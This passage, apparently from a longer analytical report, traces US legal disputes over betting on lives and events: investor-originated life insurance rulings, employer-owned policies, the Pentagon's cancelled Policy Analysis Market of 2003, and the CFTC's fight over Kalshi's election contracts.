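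Delaware, where many of the trusts were based, took a different approach in 2011. In the *Price Dawe* case, two insurers asked for a ruling that policies held by trusts were void as bets on lives. The Delaware Supreme Court held that people may insure themselves and sell the policy at market value, but not as a front for an investor who has agreed in advance to take the policy or who pays the premiums, as ThinkAdvisor's *Delaware Court Weighs in on Life Settlement Cases* (2011) explains. The seller's private intentions don't determine whether the policy is valid. A federal judge applied the ruling the next year and found that neither intending to resell a policy nor borrowing to pay the premiums was enough to void it, according to Orrick's *Delaware Federal Court Issues Important Post-Price Dawe Opinion* (2012).

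Insurers and investors are still fighting over policies from that period because the people insured are now dying. Four rulings in 2026 show that the outcome depends heavily on the state and on who arranged the policy.

| Case | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leone, Georgia Supreme Court, February | $6 million | Judges must look at all the circumstances to decide who really procured the policy |
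| Majerovic, Third Circuit, June | $8 million | Void under New Jersey law |
| Garrett, South Dakota Supreme Court, July | $10 million | Valid; the investor keeps the money |
| Freid, Eighth Circuit, July | $4 million | Void under New Jersey law |

In the Majerovic case, the investors paid every premium and were to take 90 per cent of the payout, Hilton (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects investor payouts in latest decision against STOLI*. The Scioto Trust Association had taken the same share in the case behind *Warnock v. Davis*. Jerry Freid, a retired renter, had a net worth of at most about $500,000, but his insurance application put it above $4.4 million. His daughter "laughed out loud" at that figure, Hilton (2026) reports in *Court sides with Ameritas in denying $4M STOLI payout to Wells Fargo*. In 2013 a jury convicted the broker, Michael Binday, of fraud for deceiving insurers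 in this way.

Frank Garrett's policy had a similar structure, with a trust, a loan and a lender who ended up owning the policy. But Garrett was worth at least $20 million and wanted to cover estate taxes, his loan ran for seven years, and his insurer knew about the financing. According to ArentFox Schiff's *South Dakota Supreme Court Upholds Life Settlement Investor’s Right* (2026), South Dakota has no law against investor-originated policies, and the judges left the question to the legislature.

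Voiding a policy takes away the stranger's reason to want a death, but it also benefits an insurer that has collected premiums for years and no longer has to pay the death benefit. The loss often falls on a fund that bought the policy long after the scheme. Freid's buyer had some warning, because in its own review it had described the batch of policies as perhaps the worst it had ever looked at.

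### Insuring the workforce

Employers had meanwhile become the largest group of strangers with a financial interest in other people's deaths. A company has an insurable interest in an executive whose death would cost it money. But from the 1980s insurers also sold companies and banks policies on rank-and-file workers, whose deaths would make little difference to the business. The employer paid the premiums and collected the payout. The policies appealed mainly as investments because their value grew tax-free. Many workers did not know about the policies, which newspapers were calling "janitors insurance" by 2002.

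An employer's loss L from the death of a replaceable worker is close to zero, so nearly all of the payout q is gain. The 1774 Act had tried to prevent this position, and state legislatures created it by declaring that the insurable interest existed.

Congress responded in the Pension Protection Act of 2006. For policies issued after August 2006, an employer must tell the worker in writing that it intends to insure his or her life and will receive the payout, and must state the maximum cover. The worker must consent in writing, including to cover that continues after he or she leaves the job. An employer that skips these steps pays income tax on whatever it collects above the premiums. The Act also limits the tax exemption for payouts mainly to policies on directors, highly paid staff and people who worked for the company in their last year of life.

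Consent ends the secrecy and lets a worker refuse, but it doesn't change the employer's incentive. A worker's consent is also weaker than that of someone who sells a policy, as Strub did for $400,000, because the worker may get nothing for signing a manager's form and may worry about saying no.

### Fraud, consent and disgust

Almost everyone involved in the trade in dying people's policies, including the regulators, felt some disgust at it. One of Quinn's interviewees remembered their reaction as having "a really 'ewwwww' factor". The regulators licensed the buyers anyway, and Congress gave the sellers a tax break while newspapers were still calling the business ghoulish. The regulators' rules cover the price, what sellers must be told before signing, and who may buy. Martin proposed in 2010 that only people in dire medical, family or financial circumstances should be able to sell, which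 would have turned moral unease into law, but states with settlement laws generally allow any owner to sell after a waiting period.

Fraud had a more direct effect. The SEC lost in 1996, when nobody had complained, and won in the Eleventh Circuit in 2005, when thousands of investors faced losses. The legal test was the same in both cases, so the losses may have influenced how judges applied it, although the Eleventh Circuit gave the promoter's role as its reason.

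Consent explains why dying people could sell their policies and why employers now have to ask, but it did not make policies created for investors valid. Leone and Majerovic's family had agreed to those arrangements, yet judges in New Jersey and Delaware would still void a policy that an investor had procured. They cited the old rule against wagers on lives, and this is the one case where moral objection clearly shaped the outcome. Insurers, who stood to lose billions of dollars on these policies, supported that objection by writing briefs and lobbying legislatures. Nobody with comparable money at stake had campaigned to stop people with AIDS from selling their policies.

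## The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, 2001–2003

In the summer of 2003 the US Department of Defense was preparing a market in which members of the public could bet on wars, economies and governments in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it on 28 July, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before it had opened.

The idea came from Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation. In 2000 he persuaded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative research of possible military use, to fund work on prediction markets. DARPA invited proposals in May 2001 and had chosen two firms by December. One was Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech economist John Ledyard, which subcontracted part of the work to Robin Hanson and David Porter at George Mason University. DARPA later named the whole programme FutureMAP,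 for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction, and Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, named his firm's part the Policy Analysis Market. The fullest history is *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* by Hanson, who was one of the market's designers and its main defender.

### What people would have traded

*The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, described the design in June 2003, a month before the senators attacked it. The market would cover eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. People would trade contracts on each country's economic health, civil stability, armed forces, and economic and military involvement with the United States. Five global contracts would cover US share prices, US output, world trade, deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. A third type, special events, would cover short-term yes-or-no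 questions. Traders could nominate these, and the market's operators would approve or reject them.

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business, would decide how each contract paid out. Net Exchange had hoped to cover the whole world but settled for one region because the unit charged so much to judge how unstable each country had been.

The designers cared most about bets on combinations of events. An expert on Jordan may not know how long Iraq's government could survive an American invasion, but may still have a firm view of what would happen in Jordan if it survived. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reprints the invented prices that the market's website used to illustrate this.

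| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime falls sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | 30 cents | 5 cents | 35 cents |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | 20 cents | 45 cents | 65 cents |
| Total | 50 cents | 50 cents | $1 |

Dividing 30 by 50 gives a 60 per cent chance that the monarchy falls if the Iraqi regime survives the month, and dividing 5 by 50 gives a 10 per cent chance if the regime falls. An expert who thinks 60 per cent is too low can pay 60 cents for a conditional contract. It pays $1 if the regime survives and the monarchy falls, and nothing if both survive. If the regime falls within the month, the expert gets the 60 cents back. The expert can therefore bet on the link between the two events without a view on the war.

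The number of possible combinations of events grows quickly, and each combination needs someone willing to trade it. In the first trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. His solution was an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price on any combination at any time and adjusts it after each trade, so nobody has to wait for a partner. In later laboratory tests, six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker produced more accurate prices than the other methods tested.

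A market maker of this kind loses money on average, because it trades with people who know more than it does. According to Hanson, Net Exchange had budgeted $50,000 for those losses, so it planned to limit each bet to a few tens of dollars. Looney gives the limit as $100. Hanson recalls a plan to start on 1 September with 100 testers, each given $100, and to admit the public in January 2004. According to the website, live trading would start on 1 October and there would be 10,000 traders by January.

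Polk and his colleagues also expected the most valuable traders to want anonymity. A bank would hold everyone's money, and only the bank would know who the traders were.

### The examples on the website

Polk built the website and put a sample trading screen in the background of one page. The screen showed four special events: the overthrow of Jordan's king, a North Korean missile attack, US recognition of Palestine, and the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. These were illustrations, and the operators had not approved any of them for trading. Hanson told Nextgov (*DOD's misguided bet on the future*, 2003) that the market was meant to focus on "big, aggregate" matters, such as a whole country's economy or military growth over a period.

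That defence is fair for most of the planned contracts but not all. The written design let the operators decide whether to offer contracts on assassinations. The list of permanent contracts included deaths from terrorism and deaths of American soldiers, so traders could have bet on both.

### From the press conference to the cancellation

The market was run from a politically controversial office. In 2002 John Poindexter, a retired admiral, became head of DARPA's new Information Awareness Office, and FutureMAP moved there. Poindexter had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. His main project at DARPA, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find terrorists by searching databases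 of personal records. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco 2003), a briefing for Congress, traces the controversy over the project to late 2002.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then wrote a law that barred the Pentagon from deploying the system without Congress's approval. By July 2003 the Senate's defence spending bill cut off money for the whole programme, including FutureMAP, but the House bill did not. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) reports that Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota wanted negotiators from the two chambers to keep the cut.

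On Monday 28 July the two senators held a news conference and presented the market as one of a series of examples of government waste they had been collecting. DARPA had spent about $600,000 on it and wanted $8 million for FutureMAP over the next two years. Dorgan called it "unbelievably stupid" and said people he told about it assumed he had been reading the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. According to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Wyden said they were basing their statement "on the Web site alone". He had earlier written to DARPA for details and received no answer.

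Dorgan repeated the charges on the Senate floor. In *DARPA and the Futures Market* (Dorgan, 2003), he added a question about a bioterrorist attack on Israel to the examples and told DARPA to end the project or lose the money for it. He later said that the Pentagon took the sample page down a couple of hours after the press conference.

Republicans did not defend the project. On Tuesday John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Pentagon had assured him the project would end. The Republican leader, Bill Frist, wrote to two committee chairmen about its funding, as The Washington Times (2003) reported. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told a Senate hearing that he had learned of the market from that morning's newspapers. "I share your shock at this kind of program," he said, according to AFP's *Pentagon terminates scheme for online betting on future terrorist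 attacks* (2003). He also called DARPA "brilliantly imaginative" where it needed to be.

DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, gave the official reasons in DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003). He said the programme had faced "daunting technical and market challenges". The two he mentioned were whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. He had reconsidered them "in light of the recent concerns" and decided to withdraw. Hanson says that nobody from Congress asked the designers whether the accusations were true, or whether they could drop the offending parts.

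Dorgan was still not satisfied, and on Tuesday afternoon he said that the people who thought up the market should lose their government jobs. He called the contract on American soldiers' deaths "obscene". Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003) records that Wyden demanded an end to the rest of Poindexter's programme on the same occasion. On Thursday a defence official told reporters that Poindexter would resign. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had not asked him to, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

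Poindexter submitted his resignation letter on 12 August and planned to leave on the 29th, although Hanson's history dates the resignation to one day after the cancellation. He wrote that critics had distorted the market, but admitted that a contractor had made this possible with "extremely bad examples that had not been approved", CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* reports. Between the cancellation and his letter, the Dublin exchange TradeSports let people bet on whether he would still have his job at the end of August.

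### Could attackers have made money?

Wyden warned that terrorists could bet on attacks they knew were coming and use the winnings to fund more. He gave the example of a contract on a prime minister's assassination that cost 5 cents and paid $1. Under a $100 limit, a terrorist could buy at most 2,000 of those contracts and make $1,900. The real profit would be smaller, because the market maker would raise its price with every purchase. In the inequality set out at the start, q was too small to justify any serious risk. A terrorist with dozens of false accounts could make more, but Net Exchange had set aside only $50,000 for traders to win from the market maker.

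Looney adds that a terrorist who wants to profit already has much bigger markets to use. American shares fell 2.8 per cent after the assassination of President Kennedy and 4.9 per cent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who sold shares beforehand and bought them back afterwards could have made far more than the Policy Analysis Market would pay.

The reply about identity is weaker. Wyden pointed out that DARPA would not know who the traders were, which gave terrorists "a pretty big wall to hide behind". The bank would know their identities, so investigators could presumably have traced a suspicious winner with a court order, but a careful attacker would have used someone else's name. The designers had also promised anonymity to attract people with sensitive knowledge, who would be less willing to open accounts that investigators could easily trace.

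Wyden thought that anyone who knew of an attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts. Hanson was more interested in people who would not call. He had told Reason that terrorists who bet on their own plans would be giving information away. But the limit that kept terrorists from profiting also made it unlikely that the market would gain information from them, since a terrorist would hardly reveal a planned attack for $1,900.

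### Bets placed to mislead

Terrorists might also bet against an attack they were planning, to lower the price and make the authorities relax. Net Exchange ran laboratory experiments on price manipulation from the start. Hanson and Oprea (2004), in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, later modelled a market in which one trader wants the price at a certain level and the others are unsure what that trader wants. The model supports the usual reply that other traders will correct a false price.

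This fits the record of election betting, where other traders usually undid a manipulator's work within hours or a day. But an election has thousands of observers, while a secret plot may have none outside the group planning it, in which case nobody else would know enough to correct a false price. Polk and his colleagues expected a thin market even with 10,000 traders, and a well-informed analyst could not have staked more than anyone else to push a price back. The same limit would have applied to a manipulator, so these objections don't prove that the prices would have been misleading, but they do show that Tether's question was a good one and that nobody had answered it for this kind of event.

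### A betting parlour for atrocities

Wyden called the market a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" and said that betting on terrorism was morally wrong, whatever the research on prediction showed. Dorgan asked his audience to imagine another country's government taking bets on the assassination of an American politician. He also asked how the king of Jordan would feel if he learned that an ally was taking bets on his overthrow.

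One answer is that people already bet on wars. Oil traders had priced in the chance of an invasion of Iraq before it happened, and they were not generally thought ghoulish for it. Estimating the chance that a foreign leader will die is part of an intelligence analyst's job. These points don't answer Dorgan's question about the king, which expressed more than disgust. A government that invites the public to bet on an ally's fall may offend that ally, even if no one trades the contract. The best response was to take the example off the website, which the Pentagon did within hours.

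The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a different moral complaint, that only a sophisticated and wealthy elite could use such contracts to protect themselves against attacks, leaving everyone else exposed. Looney replies that the $100 stake limit ruled this out, since nobody could insure much with that amount.

### Was it supposed to predict attacks?

Both senators treated the market as a poor tool for predicting terrorism. Wyden argued that the government should first learn to use the hard evidence it already had, since an official report the week before had found that agencies failed to read their own files on the hijackers. Hanson says the senators falsely accused the project of letting people bet on individual attacks. Looney agrees that critics were somewhat unfair on this point, because such contracts were unlikely to appear.

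Hanson is right about the Policy Analysis Market but not about FutureMAP, the programme that paid for it. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) used a sample question for FutureMAP about whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year. One contract would pay $1 if an attack took place and another would pay $1 if it did not. The report described two experiments, one with 15 to 20 invited experts and another, which matches Net Exchange's work, with a wide range of traders betting on published data series. When Tether cancelled the programme, his press release said that its purpose was to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". Senators who read DARPA's documents therefore had good grounds for their description.

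A market in attacks would also have a problem that election markets don't, because the authorities would act on the price. Suppose an attack has a 40 per cent chance if the guards do nothing and a 5 per cent chance if they are on alert, and they go on alert whenever the price is above 20 cents. Traders would sell above 20 cents, where the contract is worth 5 cents, and buy at 20 cents or below, where it is worth 40 cents, so no price is correct. Lyle Lofgren, a reader of Science News, described a similar loop in a letter, involving American troops and an Egyptian revolution. Conditional contracts can avoid this problem, with one covering an attack if the guards are on alert and another covering an attack if they are not. Looney thought such contracts could deal with the effects of US policy.

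Looney was more doubtful that markets would know enough about attacks. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly drove down the share price of Morton Thiokol, the company whose part had failed, months before an official panel identified the cause. When Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in the company's successor fell by more than 11 per cent. But this time attention turned to foam on a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen about 3 per cent. Looney concluded that the market would work best on general conditions, where it was least needed, and worst on imminent threats. He suggested a version open only to government analysts and a few outsiders.

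### A bet that works as a bounty

An older fear is that bets on deaths could reward a killing, even if nobody betting knew of a plot. Suppose 1,000 people want a man dead, and each bets $100 that he will survive the year, hoping to lose. Anyone who takes the other side of those bets and then has him killed collects $100,000, although the 1,000 never hired a killer or agreed on a plan.

An assassination market differs from ordinary moral hazard because the people who supply the money want the event to happen. In a normal market, someone who buys heavily drives up the price, which reduces the gain from causing the event. In an assassination market, the target's enemies keep selling at a low price, and the reward grows with the number of people who hate him. The scheme works only with a contract on a named person, large total stakes and a winner the police can't find.

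The Arafat example would have named a target, but the stake limit would have kept any one winner's payout small, and the bank's records would have put a killer at some risk of being identified. Looney's first objection, that someone could buy contracts on a violent act and then commit it, comes close to the fear that bets could motivate a killing. The senators did not raise that fear. They worried that terrorists who would attack anyway could also profit from the market.

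### Hanson's study of the press

Two years after the cancellation, Hanson tried to measure whether better-informed journalists had liked the market more. In *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, he examined 396 articles, which independent raters scored on a seven-point scale for the impression they gave of the market. He compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed, which the blog post *terrorism futures* lists from his abstract: whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, how long after the outcry it appeared, its length, whether it was news or opinion, the publication's prestige, and how often the publication came out.

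He found that better-informed coverage was more favourable. His colleague Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2005 that this confirmed his own impression that daily papers had been scornful and publications that came out less often had been kinder.

The independent raters are a strength of the study, since they kept Hanson from scoring articles about his own work. But he chose the six signs, and some of them would favour the market even if it was a bad idea. Most people with first-hand knowledge of the project had helped to build it, so an article that quoted one of them probably included a defence. Magazine writers covering the story a month later also needed a new angle, and after a week of ridicule, defending the project was one. The study is decent evidence that hostility faded among journalists who looked at the project for longer, but it doesn't show whether they were right or whether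 terrorists would have profited.

### What ended the project

The Pentagon cancelled the market because of claims about harm that had not been tested. The senators relied on a website, and the cancellation came within a day. Tether listed manipulation as an open question while his own contractor was running experiments on it. Nobody publicly calculated how much a terrorist could win under the stake limit.

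Disgust explains the speed of the cancellation. The project had been public for months without causing a scandal. Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, includes a March 2003 television interview entitled "Trading war futures". In May the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, quoted the question about biological weapons among many other complaints in its review of DARPA's report (EFF, 2003). The outcry began only when two senators held up a page that included Arafat's assassination as an example. Poindexter and Hanson both complained that critics had misrepresented the market, but they also blamed such examples.

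The senators were looking at Poindexter's work because they distrusted him. Wyden had been fighting the surveillance programme for months, and he told reporters on the first day that he wanted to close all of it. The Senate had voted to remove FutureMAP's funding on privacy grounds before most senators had heard of the market. AFP's *Poindexter to resign* (2003) cites an unnamed official who said Iran-Contra had made it too hard for Poindexter's unusual ideas to get a dispassionate hearing. A market run by another office might have kept its funding long enough for someone to delete the examples.

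Dorgan asked whether the CFTC would have to regulate the market and whether it broke state gambling laws, but the cancellation meant nobody had to decide. Two months after the press conference, Congress closed Poindexter's office but let some of the office's other projects continue elsewhere. The cancellation changed no law, and Congress did not adopt the special rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination and war until 2010.

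## How US law came to allow election contracts, 1988–2025

The University of Iowa opened its election market in 1988 without a licence from the CFTC. At the time, an exchange needed the agency's approval for every futures contract it listed, and the agency had never approved one on an election. In 1992 the CFTC's staff sent Iowa a no-action letter, a written promise not to recommend enforcement if the recipient meets certain conditions. A broader letter replaced it in June 1993. Iowa had to run the market for teaching and research, and to limit both the number of traders and the amount each could risk.

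In 2014 the staff sent a similar letter to Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, that let a website called PredictIt offer contracts on elections and other political questions, but not on war, terrorism or assassination. The staff withdrew the letter in 2022 and told PredictIt to close. A federal appeals court in New Orleans blocked the closure the next year, and in 2025 the staff let an American non-profit take over the market.

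These letters brought public election betting back to the United States without anyone deciding that it was legal. The caps on bets made the markets tolerable but also less accurate. The Economist observed in July 2024 that betting market prices still implied a 5 per cent chance of Michelle Obama becoming the Democratic nominee. Under the American caps, no single trader could bet enough to correct such a price.

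### The economic purpose test

A commercial exchange that wanted to list election contracts faced a harder test. From 1974 to 2000 it had to show that each new futures contract would "not be contrary to the public interest". The House of Representatives had wanted exchanges to prove that businesses could use a contract to hedge or to discover prices. The Senate preferred the broader public-interest wording, and negotiators for the two chambers recorded that it included the House's requirement. The CFTC therefore applied an economic purpose test, which asked whether businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally.

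The test was not very strict. The CFTC approved futures on consumer prices in 1985, on catastrophe insurance in 1992 and on temperatures in Atlanta in 1999. It wrote in 2026 that nobody had ever used the test to prohibit a contract. But it was arguing against reviving the test, and its statement doesn't account for any exchanges that never applied because they expected a refusal.

An advisory committee had recommended a looser approach in 1976. It argued that the agency should refuse only harmful contracts, because contracts nobody needs would fail to attract traders. That reasoning works for useless contracts unless they attract many people who only want to gamble.

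Congress repealed the test in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. An exchange no longer had to justify a contract before listing it. It could certify that the contract complied with the law and start trading it the next business day, and the CFTC had to find a legal reason to stop it. In 2008 the agency asked the public about the purpose of contracts used mainly to collect information. It received 31 comments and took no further action.

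### The film studios' ban

In March 2010 an exchange called Media Derivatives asked the CFTC to approve contracts on the opening-weekend box-office revenue of the film *Takers*. The film studios objected. A studio can influence a film's revenue through its decisions on the marketing budget, release date and number of screens. The exchange responded with rules that required large traders who also controlled those decisions to report them, required studios that traded to keep their trading staff apart from people with inside information, and barred employees who compiled the box-office figures from trading.

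The CFTC approved the film contracts in June. It found that they were not readily susceptible to manipulation, and that the film industry could hedge with them because its profits depend directly on ticket sales. About a month later Congress removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, which otherwise excludes only onions. No exchange could then list futures on box-office receipts, and the contracts never traded.

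The studios failed to persuade the regulator, but Congress then banned the contracts outright and by name. It did so even though the exchange had tried to prevent outcome manipulation, which was part of the studios' complaint. Congress did not impose the same kind of ban on contracts on war or assassination.

### The special rule of 2010

Congress dealt with those contracts in the same law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in response to the financial crisis of 2008. The special rule came late in the drafting. It was missing from the Senate draft of 15 April 2010 and appeared in an amendment two weeks later. It says that the CFTC "may determine" that event contracts are "contrary to the public interest" if they "involve" any of the following:

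- "activity that is unlawful under any Federal or State law"
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- "other similar activity" that the CFTC has found, by rule or regulation, to be contrary to the public interest

Once the CFTC makes such a finding, exchanges cannot list the contract. But the law says only that the CFTC "may" make the finding, so the decision is left to the agency, even for a contract on an assassination. The list does not mention elections, and Congress did not define "involve" or "gaming".

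The CFTC found only one discussion of the special rule in the Act's legislative history, a short exchange on the Senate floor on 15 July 2010. Dianne Feinstein complained that traders had bet billions on derivatives that "served no commercial purpose at all". She wanted the CFTC to be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly for speculation. Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the rule, said it was meant to stop markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events" and to prevent gambling through futures on events such as the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament. The two senators agreed that the rule would also cover terrorism and war.

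Lincoln's phrase about devastating events expresses fairly pure repugnance. She objected to people profiting from a disaster, whether or not they had caused it or known about it in advance. But the exchange is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole wanted. The CFTC has argued that the senators were talking about different things, Feinstein about the derivatives she blamed for the crisis and Lincoln about contracts that did not yet exist. Lincoln wrote to the agency in April 2026 that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" to advertisers and hotels, though she still wanted a ban on contracts about specific terrorist acts and the assassination of named people.

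The 2003 outcry over the Pentagon's cancelled market may well have influenced the wording of the list, but that is a guess from the resemblance, since no known record connects the two. The list includes terrorism, assassination and war, and Wyden and Dorgan had attacked betting on all three in 2003. Both men were still in the Senate in 2010, but neither took part in the floor discussion, and the CFTC's account of it does not mention the Pentagon project. The dispute over film futures was also more recent, since the exchange had applied in March and the special rule appeared in late April.

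In 2011 the CFTC turned the special rule into a regulation, which said that exchanges "shall not" list contracts that involve, relate to or refer to the activities named in the rule. One commenter asked for a definition of gaming. The agency agreed that a definition would be useful and said it might write one later.

### Why the CFTC refused Nadex and Kalshi

The North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) tested the regulation almost immediately by certifying fourteen contracts on the 2012 elections, four on control of the House and Senate and ten on individual candidates for president. The CFTC banned them on 2 April 2012. It reasoned that gaming means gambling, that state laws treat betting on elections as gambling, and that buying one of these contracts amounts to such a bet. It also found the contracts contrary to the public interest, because nobody could reasonably hedge with them and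 they might damage the integrity of elections.

The CFTC relied on the floor exchange between Feinstein and Lincoln to bring back the economic purpose test that Congress had repealed, and it found no hedging use. But a real hedging purpose did not guarantee approval. In December 2020 an exchange called ErisX proposed contracts on American football games that would have let licensed bookmakers offset their risks. It withdrew them the day before the agency's review ended, and one commissioner later said that the staff had drafted an order to prohibit them.

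Kalshi tried again in June 2023 with contracts that paid $1 for correctly predicting which party would control the House or the Senate. It barred candidates, members of Congress, paid campaign and party staff, employees of the main polling firms, and their immediate families from trading. The CFTC prohibited the contracts on 22 September 2023, with one commissioner dissenting and another abstaining. It repeated its Nadex argument about gaming and added that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because many states make election betting a crime.

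The agency also argued that control of one chamber does not affect anyone's finances directly enough, and that a contract with only two possible payouts, settling every two years, is a poor hedge. Suppose an importer would lose $10,000 from a new tariff, which has a 40 per cent chance of passing if one party wins the House and a 10 per cent chance if it loses, and the race is even. The importer's best hedge is to buy 3,000 contracts on that party. This reduces the spread of possible results (the standard deviation) from about $4,330 to $4,060, or only 6 per cent. A contract on the tariff itself would remove the uncertainty completely.

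But this doesn't show that election contracts are useless as hedges. A lobbyist whose contacts all belong to one party would get much better protection from them than the importer would. Many accepted contracts are also imperfect hedges. For example, a heating company can hedge with a contract on the temperature in one city, but its sales depend on other things too.

The CFTC's last argument was that the contracts could threaten the integrity of elections. It thought they would give people a financial reason to vote for particular candidates, and might encourage fake polls or false news meant to move the price. It added that it was poorly equipped to investigate elections. In June 2024 it proposed a general rule along the same lines. Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now* recounts Commissioner Caroline Pham's reply that the Federal Election Commission already polices campaigns.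 She also pointed out that listing futures on crop yields had not made the CFTC responsible for agriculture.

### Gaming needs a game

Kalshi sued, and Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for it on 12 September 2024. She wrote in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024) that the case was about what Congress had authorised the agency to do, not whether she liked the product. Under the special rule, the CFTC can consider whether a contract is contrary to the public interest only if the contract involves one of the listed activities.

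Cobb held that "gaming" means playing games, or playing them for stakes. If it meant staking money on any uncertain event, every event contract would be gaming and the rest of the list would be pointless. The CFTC had also offered a narrower definition, staking money on a contest between other people, which it took from a federal law on internet gambling that does not use the word "gaming". Cobb noted that the agency had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, though the Oscars are also a contest.

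Cobb then turned to the word "involve". The CFTC argued that a contract involves gaming or unlawful activity if trading it amounts to gaming or to breaking the law. Cobb rejected this reading because the same verb applies to every item on the list, and trading a contract can never amount to war, terrorism or assassination. She concluded that "involve" had to refer to the event in the contract. A contract on which party will control the House involves elections and politics, and holding an election is not illegal.

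The CFTC's reading would also have reversed the 2000 repeal. Many states define gambling as staking money on any uncertain event, so every event contract would have involved unlawful activity somewhere, and the agency could have reviewed them all. Cobb gave little weight to one senator's remarks in the floor exchange. She added that Lincoln's sporting examples suggested, if anything, that Lincoln had not meant to include elections.

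Her argument about "involve" is strong, but the one about "gaming" is more open to dispute. Some dictionaries define gaming as gambling, and Illinois, Nebraska and North Dakota mention elections in their legal definitions of gambling. A court could have accepted a middle reading, in which gaming covers bets on games and elections but not on hurricanes. The list doesn't rule out that reading, though it doesn't particularly support it either.

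The timing also helped Kalshi. When the two sides filed their main arguments, federal courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, less than three months before Cobb's ruling. Under the old rule, a judge who found the word ambiguous would probably have had to side with the CFTC. Cobb thought only one reading was workable, so she might have ruled for Kalshi anyway.

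### How much harm could the CFTC prove?

Kalshi began selling its contracts the day Cobb published her reasons, and they traded for about eight hours before an appeals court paused trading while it considered the matter. In its *Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Immediate Interim Relief* (2024), the CFTC complained that Americans would be betting, in some cases up to $100 million, "right in the heart of election season".

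The appeals court refused to keep the contracts off the market during the appeal. Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the three judges in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Millett, 2024), called the legal question "close and difficult" but did not decide it. To win a delay, the CFTC had to show that the public would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and the judges found its evidence speculative.

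Millett answered the fear that people would vote to win their bets by saying that voters already think about their own finances. The agency had no evidence that betting had distorted anyone's vote, although the Iowa Electronic Markets, PredictIt and Polymarket had taken such bets for years. Her answer is convincing for ordinary voters, but less so for a party boss who can change many votes.

The agency's best example of misinformation was an apparently fake poll from July 2017 that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow winning fell from 78 to 63 cents that day and ended at 70. Millett thought the long-term effect was negligible, since Kid Rock never ran and Stabenow won. But someone who planted the poll to make money would have needed the price to move only for an afternoon. A trader who put PredictIt's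 maximum of $850 into contracts against Stabenow at 22 cents and sold them at 37 would have made about $580 before fees. With $100,000 and the same price change, the profit would have been about $68,000.

The CFTC also cited a trader who bet heavily on Mitt Romney in 2012, possibly to make his campaign look stronger. Other traders noticed, and the attempt failed. Millett added that the agency already had its usual tools against manipulation, including subpoenas and criminal penalties, and had not explained why they would fail here.

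The weak point in her reasoning is the comparison with the older markets, which were safe partly because they were small. The table shows how much a trader with the largest permitted stake would gain on average by raising a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point, if each contract cost 50 cents.

| Market | Traders allowed in each market | Largest stake | Gain from one extra percentage point |
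|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 2,000 | $500 | $10 |
| PredictIt | 5,000 | $850 | $17 |
| Kalshi, as proposed | No limit | Up to $100 million | Up to $2 million |

The last figure is an extreme, because nobody could have bought $100 million of these contracts without driving up the price. But an absence of scandals among people who could win only a few hundred dollars is weak evidence about people who could win millions. Polymarket had no such small cap and is a better comparison, but it opened only in 2020. The judges applied the test for a temporary delay, which requires proof of likely harm, whereas a legislature could reasonably have acted on the risk alone.

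### The CFTC drops the case

The ruling let Kalshi resume trading about five weeks before the 2024 election. The court never decided the full appeal, because the agency had it dismissed in May 2025 after a change in presidential administration (Mayer Brown, 2026). In February 2026 the CFTC also withdrew its 2024 draft rule, which repeated the position the agency had lost in court. It said it wanted to reconsider the issue in light of its disputes with state governments over who regulates event contracts.

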